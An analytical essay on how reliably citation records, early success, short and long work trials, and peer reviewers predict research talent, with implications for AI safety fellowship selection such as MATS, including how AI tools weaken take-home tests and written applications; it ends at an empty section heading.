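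Because the two multiply, a scientist with a low Q gains little from writing more. Someone with a Q of 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers to expect one of them to reach 30 citations. Someone with a Q of 10 who writes as many can expect their best paper to reach about 250. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) reports the same pattern of random timing and a stable personal factor for films, songs and books.

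Luck varies far more than Q. On a logarithmic scale, the variance of luck was 0.93 and the variance of Q was 0.21, so Q accounts for only 18% of the variation in citations between papers. Averaging over more papers cancels out the luck:

| Papers by the same scientist | Share of the variation in average log citations that reflects Q | Correlation of that average with log Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 0.43 |
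| 2 | 31% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 53% | 0.73 |
| 10 | 69% | 0.83 |
| 20 | 82% | 0.90 |

These figures follow from the two variances. Sinatra and colleagues say it takes about 20 papers for the error in estimating Q to fall below 10%. That may be optimistic, because luck averaged over 20 papers still has a standard deviation of 0.22 on the log scale (the square root of 0.93/20), which is an error of about 24% in Q.

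One paper therefore narrows the plausible range of Q by only about a tenth. A correlation of 0.56 from two papers would still be higher than those of most hiring methods that Sackett's group reviewed. But it requires ten years of citations for both papers, and an applicant's papers may have been out for only months, so a selector has to read the work instead. An expert reader may see things that citations don't reflect, such as how hard the problem was, but another expert may disagree.

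Even experienced scientists are hard to forecast this way. Sinatra and colleagues used scientists' first 20 papers to predict a measure of their standing after 40 papers. The true figure was within two standard deviations of the forecast for 71% of scientists, compared with about 95% if the error bars had been accurate. The sample also leaves out people who quit research early, who are among those fellowship selectors most want to identify.

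Sinatra told Northeastern University that Q is "not a measure of the quality of a scientist" and may reflect institution, location and gender. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026), which applies the model to software developers, also warns against treating the stable factor as ability. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that the differences between scientists could arise even without talent, if scientists copy most of their citations from other papers' reference lists. A selector can use a stable difference between people without knowing its cause, but only while the cause persists. If someone's Q comes mostly from working at a famous laboratory, they may not keep it when they move to a small alignment organization.

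Q may not be entirely stable. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) modifies the model so that a person's Q rises for a while and then falls back. These streaks start at random points in a career, so an applicant's recent run of good papers might reflect a streak rather than their long-run level.

### Forecasting the h-index

In 2012 Acuna, Allesina and Kording published a formula in *Nature* for forecasting a scientist's h-index, which is the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each. The formula used five facts from a CV: the current h-index, the number of papers, the years since the first paper, the number of different journals published in, and the number of papers in leading journals.

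*On the Predictability of Future Impact in Science* (Penner, Pan and colleagues, 2013) tested the approach on 762 physicists, biologists and mathematicians. At first it seemed to work very well, explaining about 75% of the variation in h-index 15 years later for prominent physicists and biologists.

Much of that accuracy was an illusion. An h-index can never fall, so the future figure includes everything the scientist has already achieved. Penner and colleagues imagined scientists whose h-index grows each year by a random amount unrelated to anything before. After t years, the correlation between the current figure and the one Δt years later is:

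correlation = √(t / (t + Δt))

If growth in the h-index were entirely unpredictable, a scientist's h-index thirty years into a career would still correlate at 0.87 with its value ten years later. Three years into a career, the correlation would be only 0.48. The formula was therefore bound to look accurate for senior scientists and less accurate for junior ones. Penner and colleagues built artificial careers from randomly drawn yearly increases, and a simple forecast scored even better on them than the full formula had on real scientists.

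Penner and colleagues then tried to forecast only the increase in the h-index, which is closer to what an employer wants to know. The formula became much less accurate, and it did worst for people one year past their first paper. They also divided careers into five-year periods and, for each period, counted only the citations that papers published in that period received before it ended. The correlations between one period and the next were low but real, and lower still among younger researchers.

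*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, describes the reliability of such forecasts for early-career researchers as nearly nonexistent. This somewhat overstates the evidence. Penner and colleagues treated the predictability of their prominent scientists' careers as an upper limit, but those scientists had all succeeded, and limiting a sample to a narrow range of outcomes lowers correlations. The younger scientists in the study included assistant professors at the top 50 American physics departments, who were also not a random sample. Early papers may forecast more among everyone who starts research, including those who leave, than this study could detect.

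### High odds and many misses

The Olympiad and athletics results look contradictory mainly because they measure different things: how much early success raises a person's chances, and how many of the eventual stars had early success. There are figures for both in athletics.

Güllich and colleagues report that athletes who compete internationally as juniors have 49 times the odds of others of doing so as seniors. In a hypothetical group of 100,000 young athletes, 1,000 compete internationally as juniors. If 18% of them also do so as seniors, that is 180 people. Since these make up only 28% of senior internationals, another 463 must come from the remaining 99,000, or about 0.5% of that group. The odds for the two groups then differ by a factor of 47, close to the reported 49. Yet most senior internationals come from the second group, because it is 99 times as large.

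The figures that suggest early and adult stars are different people therefore also imply an excellent forecast. If performance at both ages follows a bell curve, they correspond to a correlation of about 0.67 across all the athletes, which is higher than Sackett and colleagues estimate for any single hiring method. The same thing happens with any predictor of rare success. Here "early stars" are the top 1% on some early measure and "adult stars" are the top 1% later:

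| Correlation between early and later performance | Early stars per 100 who become adult stars | How many times higher their odds are than other people's | Share of the two groups who are different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | over 99% |
| 0.3 | 6 | 6 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 13 | 17 | 93% |
| 0.7 | 27 | 49 | 85% |

When an outcome is rare, a correlation can understate how well early success predicts it. Agarwal and Gaule's figures imply a correlation of only about 0.07 between a participant's Olympiad score and winning a Fields Medal, because almost nobody wins one. But they estimate that someone who scored 20 points above average was about four times as likely to win one as the average participant.

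Güllich and colleagues conclude that for finding future world-class performers, "early top performance is not a sensible selection criterion". In the athletics example, a programme with 1,000 places that took all the junior internationals would get 180 future senior internationals, while a lottery would get about 6. Rejecting the criterion would be justified only if another one identified more than 180. One may exist, but the review didn't test any by applying it to a pool of young people and following them up.

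Fellowship programmes can't expect early success to predict careers as well as it does in athletics. The 0.67 figure covers everyone from hobbyists to future Olympians, whereas most applicants for research fellowships are already well above average at mathematics, programming or academic work. Sprinting is also much the same at 17 and at 25, but a student who does well on a supervisor's problem may later have to choose problems alone. The 463 athletes whom early results missed would still be hard to find, because a programme that excluded the junior internationals and chose at random from everyone else would need to admit about 214 people for each one who eventually succeeded.

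## How much a short trial reveals

A programme that can't rely on early achievements can still give applicants some research to do and watch how they get on. This shows how well someone works now, on a particular problem, with a particular amount of help, but the people selecting fellows also want to know whether applicants will improve, work without close supervision and choose good problems. MATS considers knowing when to abandon a line of research part of research taste, but hardly anyone gets far enough in a two-hour test to face that choice.

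### Why one project says little

The result of a research project depends partly on luck. A problem may turn out easier than it looked, or a bug may use up half the time. Suppose that when the same people each do two projects, the results correlate at 0.25. A single project then has a reliability of 0.25. That figure is a guess, but it is not far from the 18% of the variation in papers' citations that Sinatra and colleagues traced to the scientist. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k projects, where r is the reliability of one:

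reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

| Number of projects | Reliability of the average result | Correlation with the person's long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

A correlation of 0.50 from one project would be higher than that of any hiring method in the table from Sackett and colleagues. But it is an upper limit, because it measures how well one project predicts others of the same kind, and a research career may need other skills. The formula also assumes that luck on one project is unrelated to luck on the next. A selector would learn less than the formula predicts from four projects on one topic with one mentor, and might also learn less from a single project four times as long, if everything in it depends on the first choice of problem.

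Growth is much harder to measure than skill, because comparing someone's second project with their first combines the luck in both results. If each result has a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.25, luck accounts for 0.75 of the variance in each result and adds 1.5 to the variance of the difference. If people's true improvement has a standard deviation of 0.3, it adds only 0.09. About 6% of the variance in apparent improvement would then be real, and most people who seemed to be improving fast would just have been luckier on their second project than on their first.

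### A few hours

For summer 2026, many of MATS's empirical streams used a research-taste test in which applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction. *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, an internal MATS analysis, covers the 393 people who took it. The test predicted whether at least one stream would rank an applicant with an AUC of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.69). The application score had an AUC of 0.62 among the same people.

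| Result on the research-taste test | Applicants | Average score | Share whom at least one stream ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 46 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 35 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI | 24 | 64 | 12% |

Work test scores overlapped heavily between the applicants whom streams ranked and those they did not. According to MATS's *D4 — Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*, the middle half of the ranked applicants scored between 50 and 60, and the middle half of the rest scored between 45 and 55.

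Mentors choose which applicants to rank before those applicants have done any research for them. MATS had no mentor evaluations for that cohort when it ran the analysis in May 2026, so it couldn't check whether people with high scores went on to do better work. The mentors also seem to have known the scores, since MATS writes that streams "looked past the score" of applicants who had misused AI. The AUC may therefore be partly due to mentors using the scores to decide whom to rank.

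The test's most promising feature is that its scores had almost no correlation with the application score (0.03). Combining two unrelated predictors with AUCs of 0.63 and 0.62 would give an AUC of about 0.68. But everyone who took the test had already passed a cut based on the application score, which may have hidden a stronger correlation (range restriction). MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that the application score also had almost no correlation with an outside five-hour take-home test, but that result has the same range restriction problem.

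Despite the low correlation, the taste test is not mostly noise. Its two parts correlate at 0.64, which by the Spearman-Brown formula gives the whole test a reliability of 0.78. That is probably an overestimate, because applicants did both parts on the same scenario, and someone who happened to know the subject well would have done well on both.

The AUC compares applicants who took the test only with one another. Streams chose whether to use the test, and the applicants who took it had better application scores than those who didn't. MATS warns that this makes the AUC too high, but restricting the group could just as easily have lowered it. The 24 applicants flagged for misusing AI did lower it, because they scored as well as the top tier but streams ranked only three of them. Without them, the AUC would probably be about 0.66. A more serious problem is that anyone who used AI and wasn't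 caught is still in the top tiers.

The equivalent test for policy applicants did worse. Among 82 people who took a writing test, the applicants that streams ranked and the ones they didn't both averaged 3.2, although the takeaways in the MATS analysis describe the ranked applicants as scoring visibly higher. Only 16 applicants were ranked, so the test could still have some value.

MATS has since made its tests a standard stage for the empirical track. In the winter 2027 round, the initial application included a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Applicants who passed the first stage then took one or two assessments of research taste and technical skill before choosing streams. The coding assessment took three to five hours. With a common test, MATS will be able to compare fellows' scores with their later performance across streams, although range restriction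 will still apply.

### Days and weeks

Nanda's 12-hour application task can take up to 20 hours, plus up to two for writing a summary, and applicants can study for as long as they like beforehand. That is enough time to form a hypothesis, find evidence against it and change course, so the write-up can show some research taste, though only on a single project.

The second stage, the five-week online phase, adds another project. In DMANET's timetable for summer 2026, this phase reduces the group from about 32 people to about eight, who go on to twelve weeks of research in person. In the format Nanda described for the previous round, participants prepare part time for three weeks, then work full time in pairs on a two-week research sprint. The results of the sprint largely decide who continues.

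If a sprint has a reliability of 0.25 among these 32 people, the eight with the best results would average about 0.6 standard deviations above the group in underlying ability. The best researcher of the 32 would have about a two-in-three chance of being selected, compared with one in four in a lottery. The sprint may well be more reliable than that, since it involves perhaps five times as much work as the application task. But a strong partner can make up for a weak one, and a selector who sees only the finished project can't tell which of them had the ideas.

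Nanda's staged approach lets selectors assess each finalist twice, on different problems and weeks apart, which is better than one long assessment on the same problem. The second stage also gives people who don't advance some work to show others. In one cohort, five of them found other MATS mentors through taking part, and Nanda helped eight to ten of them turn their sprint projects into papers. So the cut from 32 to eight evidently removed people who could do publishable research with help. Nobody has published a comparison of how those who advanced and those who didn't did later.

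### Months

Twelve people took part in Open Philanthropy's three-month trial in 2018. Nearly all of them did one large project on the likely impact of the organisation's farm animal welfare programme, plus at least one closer to their own specialty. Muehlhauser writes that in most cases the assessors didn't feel able to judge well who would suit the job until roughly two months in. He doubted that they could do so much sooner than four to six weeks, even for candidates who had reached the late stages.

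One reason was that much of the work was new. Open Philanthropy wanted its analysts to evaluate its past grants and question the premises behind its choice of causes, and it was still finding out what that work should look like. A physics supervisor can point to the model achievements Kuhn described, but Open Philanthropy had few finished examples to show. People therefore struggled to tell what good work looked like or how theirs would be judged.

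Some of the shorter tests earlier in the process came from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had refined them over several years and knew what a good answer looked like. Muehlhauser found these fairer and more reliable, but less relevant to the job. A new test that imitated evaluating a grant was more relevant, but may have favored people who already knew certain ideas. An alignment fellowship faces the same choice between a coding test with a clear answer key and a research question that only people who have read certain blog posts will recognize.

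Two months is not the minimum for every trial. The twelve had already done very well on three work tests, and telling finalists apart takes longer than telling a strong applicant from a weak one. Open Philanthropy also hired one person without a trial because their work tests were outstanding. A "good read" is a feeling of confidence, which tends to grow with time whether or not the judgment gets more accurate. Muehlhauser reports no check of the assessors' views against later performance, and he suspected that several of the people Open Philanthropy couldn't take on might excel there in future. The trial was meant to find people who could contribute immediately, which is different from finding people with promise.

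Employers in AI safety gave MATS conflicting advice about how long a trial should last. Some found three-month fellowship projects too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them screen four to five times as many people.

Both positions make sense, depending on what the employer is trying to find out. An employer that wants to hire four people and can supervise 12 at a time could try 12 people for three months or 36 people for one month each. If each month provides as much evidence as one project with a reliability of 0.25, three months have a reliability of 0.50. The four who did best among the 12 would then average 0.72 standard deviations above the group in ability, and the four who did best among the 36 would average 0.82. Shorter trials therefore select slightly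 better people, as long as the extra 24 are as promising as the first 12 and the first month reveals as much as the later ones. Muehlhauser's experience suggests that the first month reveals less when the work is new. If independence takes more than a month to show, one-month trials won't reveal it, however many people the employer tries.

A longer trial helps only if someone observes the person closely. MATS fellows write a research plan during the fellowship, and reviewers score it. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that these scores correlated only weakly with mentors' evaluations (0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three cohorts) and hardly at all with later publications. The reviewers and mentors may have valued different things, and the most recent cohort had little time to publish. Still, reviewers who read one document from a three-month project evidently don't learn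 what the mentor learned.

The fellowship filters people only lightly before the next stage. Fellows with a strong project and their mentor's endorsement can apply to stay for another six to twelve months, and MATS's *Frequently asked questions* puts recent acceptance rates at about 80%. Employers who wait until an extension ends can judge up to 15 months of work, which is probably long enough to see whether someone can choose a second problem after finishing the first.

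### When applicants can use AI

A trial is informative only if the applicant's skill affects the result. Language models most threaten this link in short tasks with a clear goal, which are also the easiest to mark. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes a take-home test that Anthropic has used since early 2024 to hire engineers who make its code run faster. Applicants had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip, and they could use AI. About 1,000 people took the test over a year and a half. Anthropic hired several of the team's best engineers straight from an undergraduate degree because they did well on it.

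By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude, Anthropic's own model. A newer version, Claude Opus 4, then beat almost all of them. Hume rebuilt the test to begin where that model started to struggle, and cut the time to two hours because scheduling the longer test was causing weeks of delay. The new test worked for several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human result within the two hours.

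Hume didn't want to ban AI, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because engineers use AI on the job. If applicants had to beat Claude by a wide margin, they would always be catching up with what it had already done, because they typically spend half the time understanding the problem. Hume next tried a problem from real work at Anthropic, but Claude solved that too. The version that held up uses puzzles with a tiny and very unusual set of instructions. Hume regrets losing the realism but thinks the new test may be less noisy because it has more independent parts, as the Spearman-Brown formula would predict.

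Early scores on the puzzles agreed well with the quality of applicants' past work, but the puzzles may not stay hard for AI models. Elicit's *Engineering interviews in the era of agents* describes the same problem at another company, where Opus 4.5 solved a new take-home test almost immediately. Models have improved a great deal since then.

Written applications have also become less informative. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a bid and a short proposal. Before language models, a tailored proposal was a sign of effort, and workers who made an effort were more likely to complete the job. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised the chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. After language models spread, employers' preference for tailored proposals fell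 sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the person hired would finish the job. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which proposals carry no information. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The model was fitted to data from before language models, so these figures estimate what the lost signal was worth and don't measure what has happened since. Employers lost almost nothing overall because the less able workers they hired were also cheaper, but a fellowship that pays everyone the same stipend would not get that saving.

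MATS applicants use these tools as well. MATS's *B7 — Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* ran the written answers from summer 2026 through a program that detects AI-generated text. The program flagged at least one answer from 37% of the 2,104 applicants. Streams ranked these applicants somewhat less often, but the link was weak (an AUC of 0.57). The detector makes mistakes, especially with non-native speakers who use AI only to edit. For winter 2027, MATS banned the use of language models for any of the writing unless a particular test or form allowed it. A ban makes honest applicants compete with those who break it undetected. Selectors who allow AI, as Nanda does, learn how well applicants use their tools.

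An experiment on AI models shows how a trial could separate one part of research taste from coding. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 24 human experts and 20 models a set of eight machine learning problems. Participants decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent carried out the experiments for everyone. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time. At least two experts tried each problem, and the human attempts took a median of 67 hours of work.

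The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing time to match the best expert on each problem (a ratio of 2.3, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about $280 per attempt, compared with about $9,100 for an expert. A fellowship that sets a fixed problem with a clear score and allows AI may learn little about applicants beyond which model they used.

A selector could still borrow the design. The experts' results varied widely even though all had relevant research experience. Luck must account for some of the spread, but people also seem to differ in how well they choose experiments. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance alone, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. A selector can look for habits like this in the record of a trial, and they depend less on luck than the final score does. But even the experts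 needed practice with the format. The system rejected many of their early proposals, mostly for being too vague, and the rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten hours of computing time. A test that lasted only an afternoon would have ended while they were still learning the format.

TasteVal leaves out the choice of problem, which Jaffe and Sherburn consider a significant part of taste. It also provides a clear measure of progress, which researchers often have to devise. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld that measure on four of the problems, the models did about half as well, though with so few problems this could be chance. No human experts tried that version. Jaffe and Sherburn also didn't compare the experts' results with how their research careers had gone, so nobody knows whether doing well on such a task predicts anything else. For now, a task like Nanda's, where the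 applicant has to find a problem worth solving, seems harder to hand over to a model.

### What trials cost applicants

MATS usually accepts 4 to 7% of applicants. At that rate, if a stream began with a 12-hour task, applicants would together spend between 170 and 300 hours on it for each place, and people who didn't get in would do nearly all of that work. Giving everyone a short test and only a few a long one takes far less of applicants' time, but strong applicants whom the short test misses never get to take the long one.

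The hours also tend to fall within a short period. According to *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, MATS applicants get around a week to complete the second stage, including coding and research-taste tests that took about an hour and a half each. A student between terms can manage that more easily than a parent with a full-time job. Nanda's five-week phase is even harder to combine with other work, and most of its events take place in the evening in Britain, when it is the middle of the night in much of Asia.

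Open Philanthropy tried to make its long trial affordable for participants by offering a salary, health insurance, help with housing and moving, and three months of severance pay for anyone it didn't hire. Muehlhauser reports that fewer than 1% of applicants explicitly withdrew, and took this as a sign that Open Philanthropy had lost fewer good candidates to the demands of the process than it had feared. But that figure excludes people who saw what the process involved and never applied. Participants also said the trial was more stressful than Open Philanthropy had realised.

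Hunt (2021), in *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team*, acknowledges that Open Philanthropy's long hiring process doesn't work for some people who need a job soon, and that others take a competing offer before it ends. The organisation accepted these losses because it thought hiring on too little information would be worse. Hunt also describes benefits for applicants. Open Philanthropy marked its work tests without knowing whose they were, and found that impressive résumés were surprisingly poor predictors of the results. Some people withdrew because the test showed them that they would dislike the job.

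Fellowships exclude some people regardless of how they would do on the test. MATS pays $1,600 a week and provides housing, so people without savings can take part, but it normally requires 40 hours a week for 12 weeks. It can arrange visas for the United States but not for Britain, and people on those visas must attend full-time. In Open Philanthropy's 2018 round, about 40% of all applicants and 30% of the 58 who did best on the work tests needed a visa to work in the United States. A trial also misses people who never hear about it, and 90% of those 58 had come through several sources in the organisation's existing networks.

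MATS routinely accepts people who have applied many times, and it doesn't count a previous rejection against them. If it averaged applicants' test scores across rounds, each new attempt would make the estimate of their ability more reliable. It would have to use different tasks each time and allow for any improvement since the first attempt.

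## Whether judges agree when a field lacks quality criteria

If two equally qualified judges would reach opposite decisions about the work an applicant produces in a trial, the applicant's result depends on who reads it. Fellowships rarely ask two people to judge the same applicant independently, so most evidence on whether judges agree comes from conferences and funding agencies, many of them in fields with well-established standards.

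### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two committees that worked independently. These committees should agree more easily than judges choosing fellows, because machine learning researchers share benchmarks and mathematics, and the reviewers see finished research.

In 2014 the committees reached opposite decisions on 43 of 166 papers, and each rejected about half of what the other accepted. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) found little change when the experiment was repeated in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of papers, compared with 35% if they had decided at random. Counting the many borderline cases as agreement lowers the figure to 16%. But on 24 papers, the committees reached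 opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also worked out what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective:

| Papers accepted | Share of submissions | Share of accepted papers that the other committee would reject | Improvement over random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for talks or special mention | 3% | 89% | 8% |
| All except the weakest accepted papers | 16% | 63% | 25% |
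| The actual decisions | 23% | 51% | 35% |
| Also the best of the rejected papers | 34% | 43% | 35% |

The top row exaggerates the problem somewhat, since the choice of talks also depended on whether they would interest a broad audience. But some of the pattern is unavoidable, because the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.59. Suppose both sets of scores follow a bell curve and each committee chooses the top 5%, which is about the share of applicants who get offers from MATS. With that correlation, the committees would have only about 30% of their choices in common.

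In a survey at the same conference, even co-authors who ranked papers they had written together disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, went back to the 2014 experiment, which they had run. They split each reviewer's score into three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

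The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so after removing leniency, about half the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share. This estimate may overstate how much reviewers agree. If one review had a reliability of 0.5, the averages of two sets of three reviewers should correlate at 0.75 by the Spearman-Brown formula, but the committees' averages correlated at only 0.55. A correlation of 0.55 implies a reliability of about 0.29 for one review. Reviewers on the same committee may have influenced one another, which would look like agreement about the paper.

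Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence counted the papers' citations. Among the 414 accepted papers, quality scores had no detectable correlation with citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22, and the most-cited of these had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers and bad at identifying strong ones.

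The narrower range of scores among accepted papers explains part of that contrast. If scores predicted citations equally well at every level, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would imply about 0.15 among accepted ones. The observed correlation of 0.05 is two standard errors lower, so scores probably become less informative near the top. The best predictor of citations for accepted papers was reviewers' stated confidence (a correlation of 0.25), perhaps because reviewers felt surer about clearly written papers.

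### Reviewers of grants

Grant reviewers have a harder job, since they judge research that nobody has done yet. Pier, Brauer and colleagues recreated the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018). They found no agreement among reviewers about the quality of the applications, and the outcome of a review seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposal.

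Discussion made the reviewers look more consistent than they were. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, a set of slides by Carnes and Pier (2017) on the same project, reports agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before the panels met. Afterwards, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels, because the members of each panel had converged on a view that other panels didn't share. Similarly, if fellowship interviewers confer before they score an applicant, their agreement doesn't show that another group of interviewers would agree with them.

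The NIH had funded all 25 applications, however, so the reviewers were comparing good proposals with other good proposals. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) shows that such a sample can easily produce a reliability estimate of zero even when reviewers agree across the full range of proposals. The estimate from these 25 applications was also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval reaching 0.14. In two datasets that also included weak applications, reliability was above 0.6. If that is the reliability of three reviewers' average score, the reliability of one reviewer's score would be about 0.33.

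Two other results fit this explanation. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund poor applications 81 to 82% of the time, and top applications 33 to 35% of the time. Chance explains some of that gap, because reviewers who reject most applications will often reject the same ones. *Applicants as reviewers* compares a panel with a system in which applicants review one another. The panel chose 11 proposals and the applicants chose 10. Only three proposals were on both lists, although the panel process had shortlisted nine of the applicants' 10.

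With enough reviewers, a funder can average out much of the disagreement. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*, had 412 scientists review 48 proposals, with about 26 reviewers for each. They estimated that the average of three reviewers' ratings has a reliability of 0.2, and that reaching 0.5 takes 12 reviewers, or at least 17 for ratings of the research's significance. The reliability estimates are probably low, because the NIH eventually funded all 48 projects, half at the first attempt and half after revision, so the sample included few very weak ones.

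Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, and Forscher and colleagues suspect this is because anyone can count publications and grants. Reviewers can agree on these counts whether or not the counts identify good scientists. A fellowship committee would probably agree more about applicants' CVs than about their ideas, and might then give the CVs too much weight.

### Whether the scores predict results

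Reviewers who disagree could still be right on average. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested this on 137,215 grants that the NIH had awarded between 1980 and 2008. The NIH gives each application a percentile score, and lower is better. Li and Agha compared grants that the same kind of panel had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for applicants' publications, earlier grants and institutions. Grants that scored one standard deviation worse (about 10 points) produced 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and about 22% fewer papers among the 0.1% most cited. So the reviewers seem to have seen something in the proposals that was not in the applicants' records.

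Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, objected that the data included many grants with scores too poor to win funding today, so they kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better. Among these, the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in productivity, and its AUC for separating the more-cited half from the less-cited half was 0.54. Of the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations. Only grants in about the best two percentiles clearly did better than those with worse scores.

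The two findings are compatible. In the data that Fang and colleagues used, each percentile point lower was associated with about 10 more citations, so a grant scored at 5 would average nearly 100 more citations than one scored at 15. The average grant in the full sample had 291 citations. That difference matters to an agency that funds thousands of projects, but it is little help in predicting how any single project will do, because the standard deviation of citations was 574.

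Some of the 10 citations per point may come from timing, because newer grants tended to have better scores and papers now collect more citations than they used to. Fang and colleagues couldn't adjust for the year. Li and Agha did, and their result held, though over the wider range of scores. Both teams studied only funded grants and measured success mainly by publications and citations. For a fellowship, the comparison suggests that scores can be useful for choosing a cohort but still too weak to say with confidence that the 100th applicant is better than the 150th.

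### Less settled fields

Judges in the humanities or a new field like alignment may not disagree far more than judges in established sciences, who already disagree this much. The sociologist Stephen Cole argued for this view in the 1980s, distinguishing a science's core, the small set of results that everyone learns, from its research frontier, where new work appears. Physicists agree about their core far more than sociologists do, but Cole found no clear difference in agreement between natural and social sciences at the frontier.

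A much larger study mostly supports Cole. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, whose reviewers scored applications from 1 to 7. Disagreement was highest in the humanities and lowest in mathematics and natural science, but the gap was small. Humanities reviewers were on average 0.07 points further from their group's mean score, when the typical distance was 0.57. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the three funders that each had one programme, all in medicine and health.

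An earlier Austrian study had found the opposite order, with higher reliability in the humanities than in the biosciences. The studies used different measures. Reliability compares disagreement about each application with how much the applications differ, so it can be high even where reviewers disagree a lot, if some applications are much better than others. The same issue affects an apparent counterexample, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015), which found that reviewers of 24,897 European proposals typically differed from their group's average by only 5.4 points out of 100. That agreement is much less impressive if nearly all proposals score between 75 and 95 than if they range from 20 to 95.

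Specialists chosen for their knowledge of a topic disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, though Hesselberg and colleagues had expected them to agree more. Only 3% of the variation in disagreement came from stable habits of particular reviewers, so removing a few eccentric ones would barely reduce disagreement. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality? (2026)* attributes low agreement to the many-sided nature of the task, not mainly to incompetent reviewers.

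None of these studies covers alignment, but they make it unlikely that a shared paradigm, in Kuhn's sense, would by itself make selectors agree about new work. Physics funders do have a better way to check afterwards which reviewers were right, because a proposal that divided them may lead to a result that everyone accepts ten years later. Alignment researchers may still disagree after ten years about whether a result mattered.

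### Predicting which idea will work

Experts sometimes agree completely about what counts as success and still can't predict it. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), 25 researchers in natural language processing compared pairs of ideas from published AI papers, such as two ways of getting past a model's safeguards, and predicted which had done better on a set of benchmarks. They worked in groups of five on topics they knew, including alignment.

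The majority vote of five experts was right for 48.9% of the 45 pairs, no better than chance. Picking the best expert on each topic after seeing the results raised accuracy to only 60%. A version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs was right for 64.4%.

Forty-five pairs is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the experts runs from about 34% to 64%. These pairs also seem to have been harder than usual, because the same model got 77% right on the full set of 1,585. The experts spent nine minutes on each pair, less time than most mentors spend with a serious applicant. So experts may be somewhat better than chance at this, but the result makes it unlikely that they are highly skilled.

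Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to agreement among conference reviewers. However, five people voting by coin toss would agree with their own majority 69% of the time. The 75% corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.2 between two experts' votes, similar to the correlation between two grant reviewers. Some of the agreement may have come from shared mistakes, since ideas with more complicated mathematics often misled the experts.

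The trained model did better because it had thousands of past cases with clear outcomes. Off-the-shelf models of the time did no better than chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation (2026)* extends the approach to 11,488 pairs of ideas. Nobody could assemble such a dataset for conceptual alignment research, which has no benchmark for determining which of two ideas did better.

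### Mentor ratings at MATS

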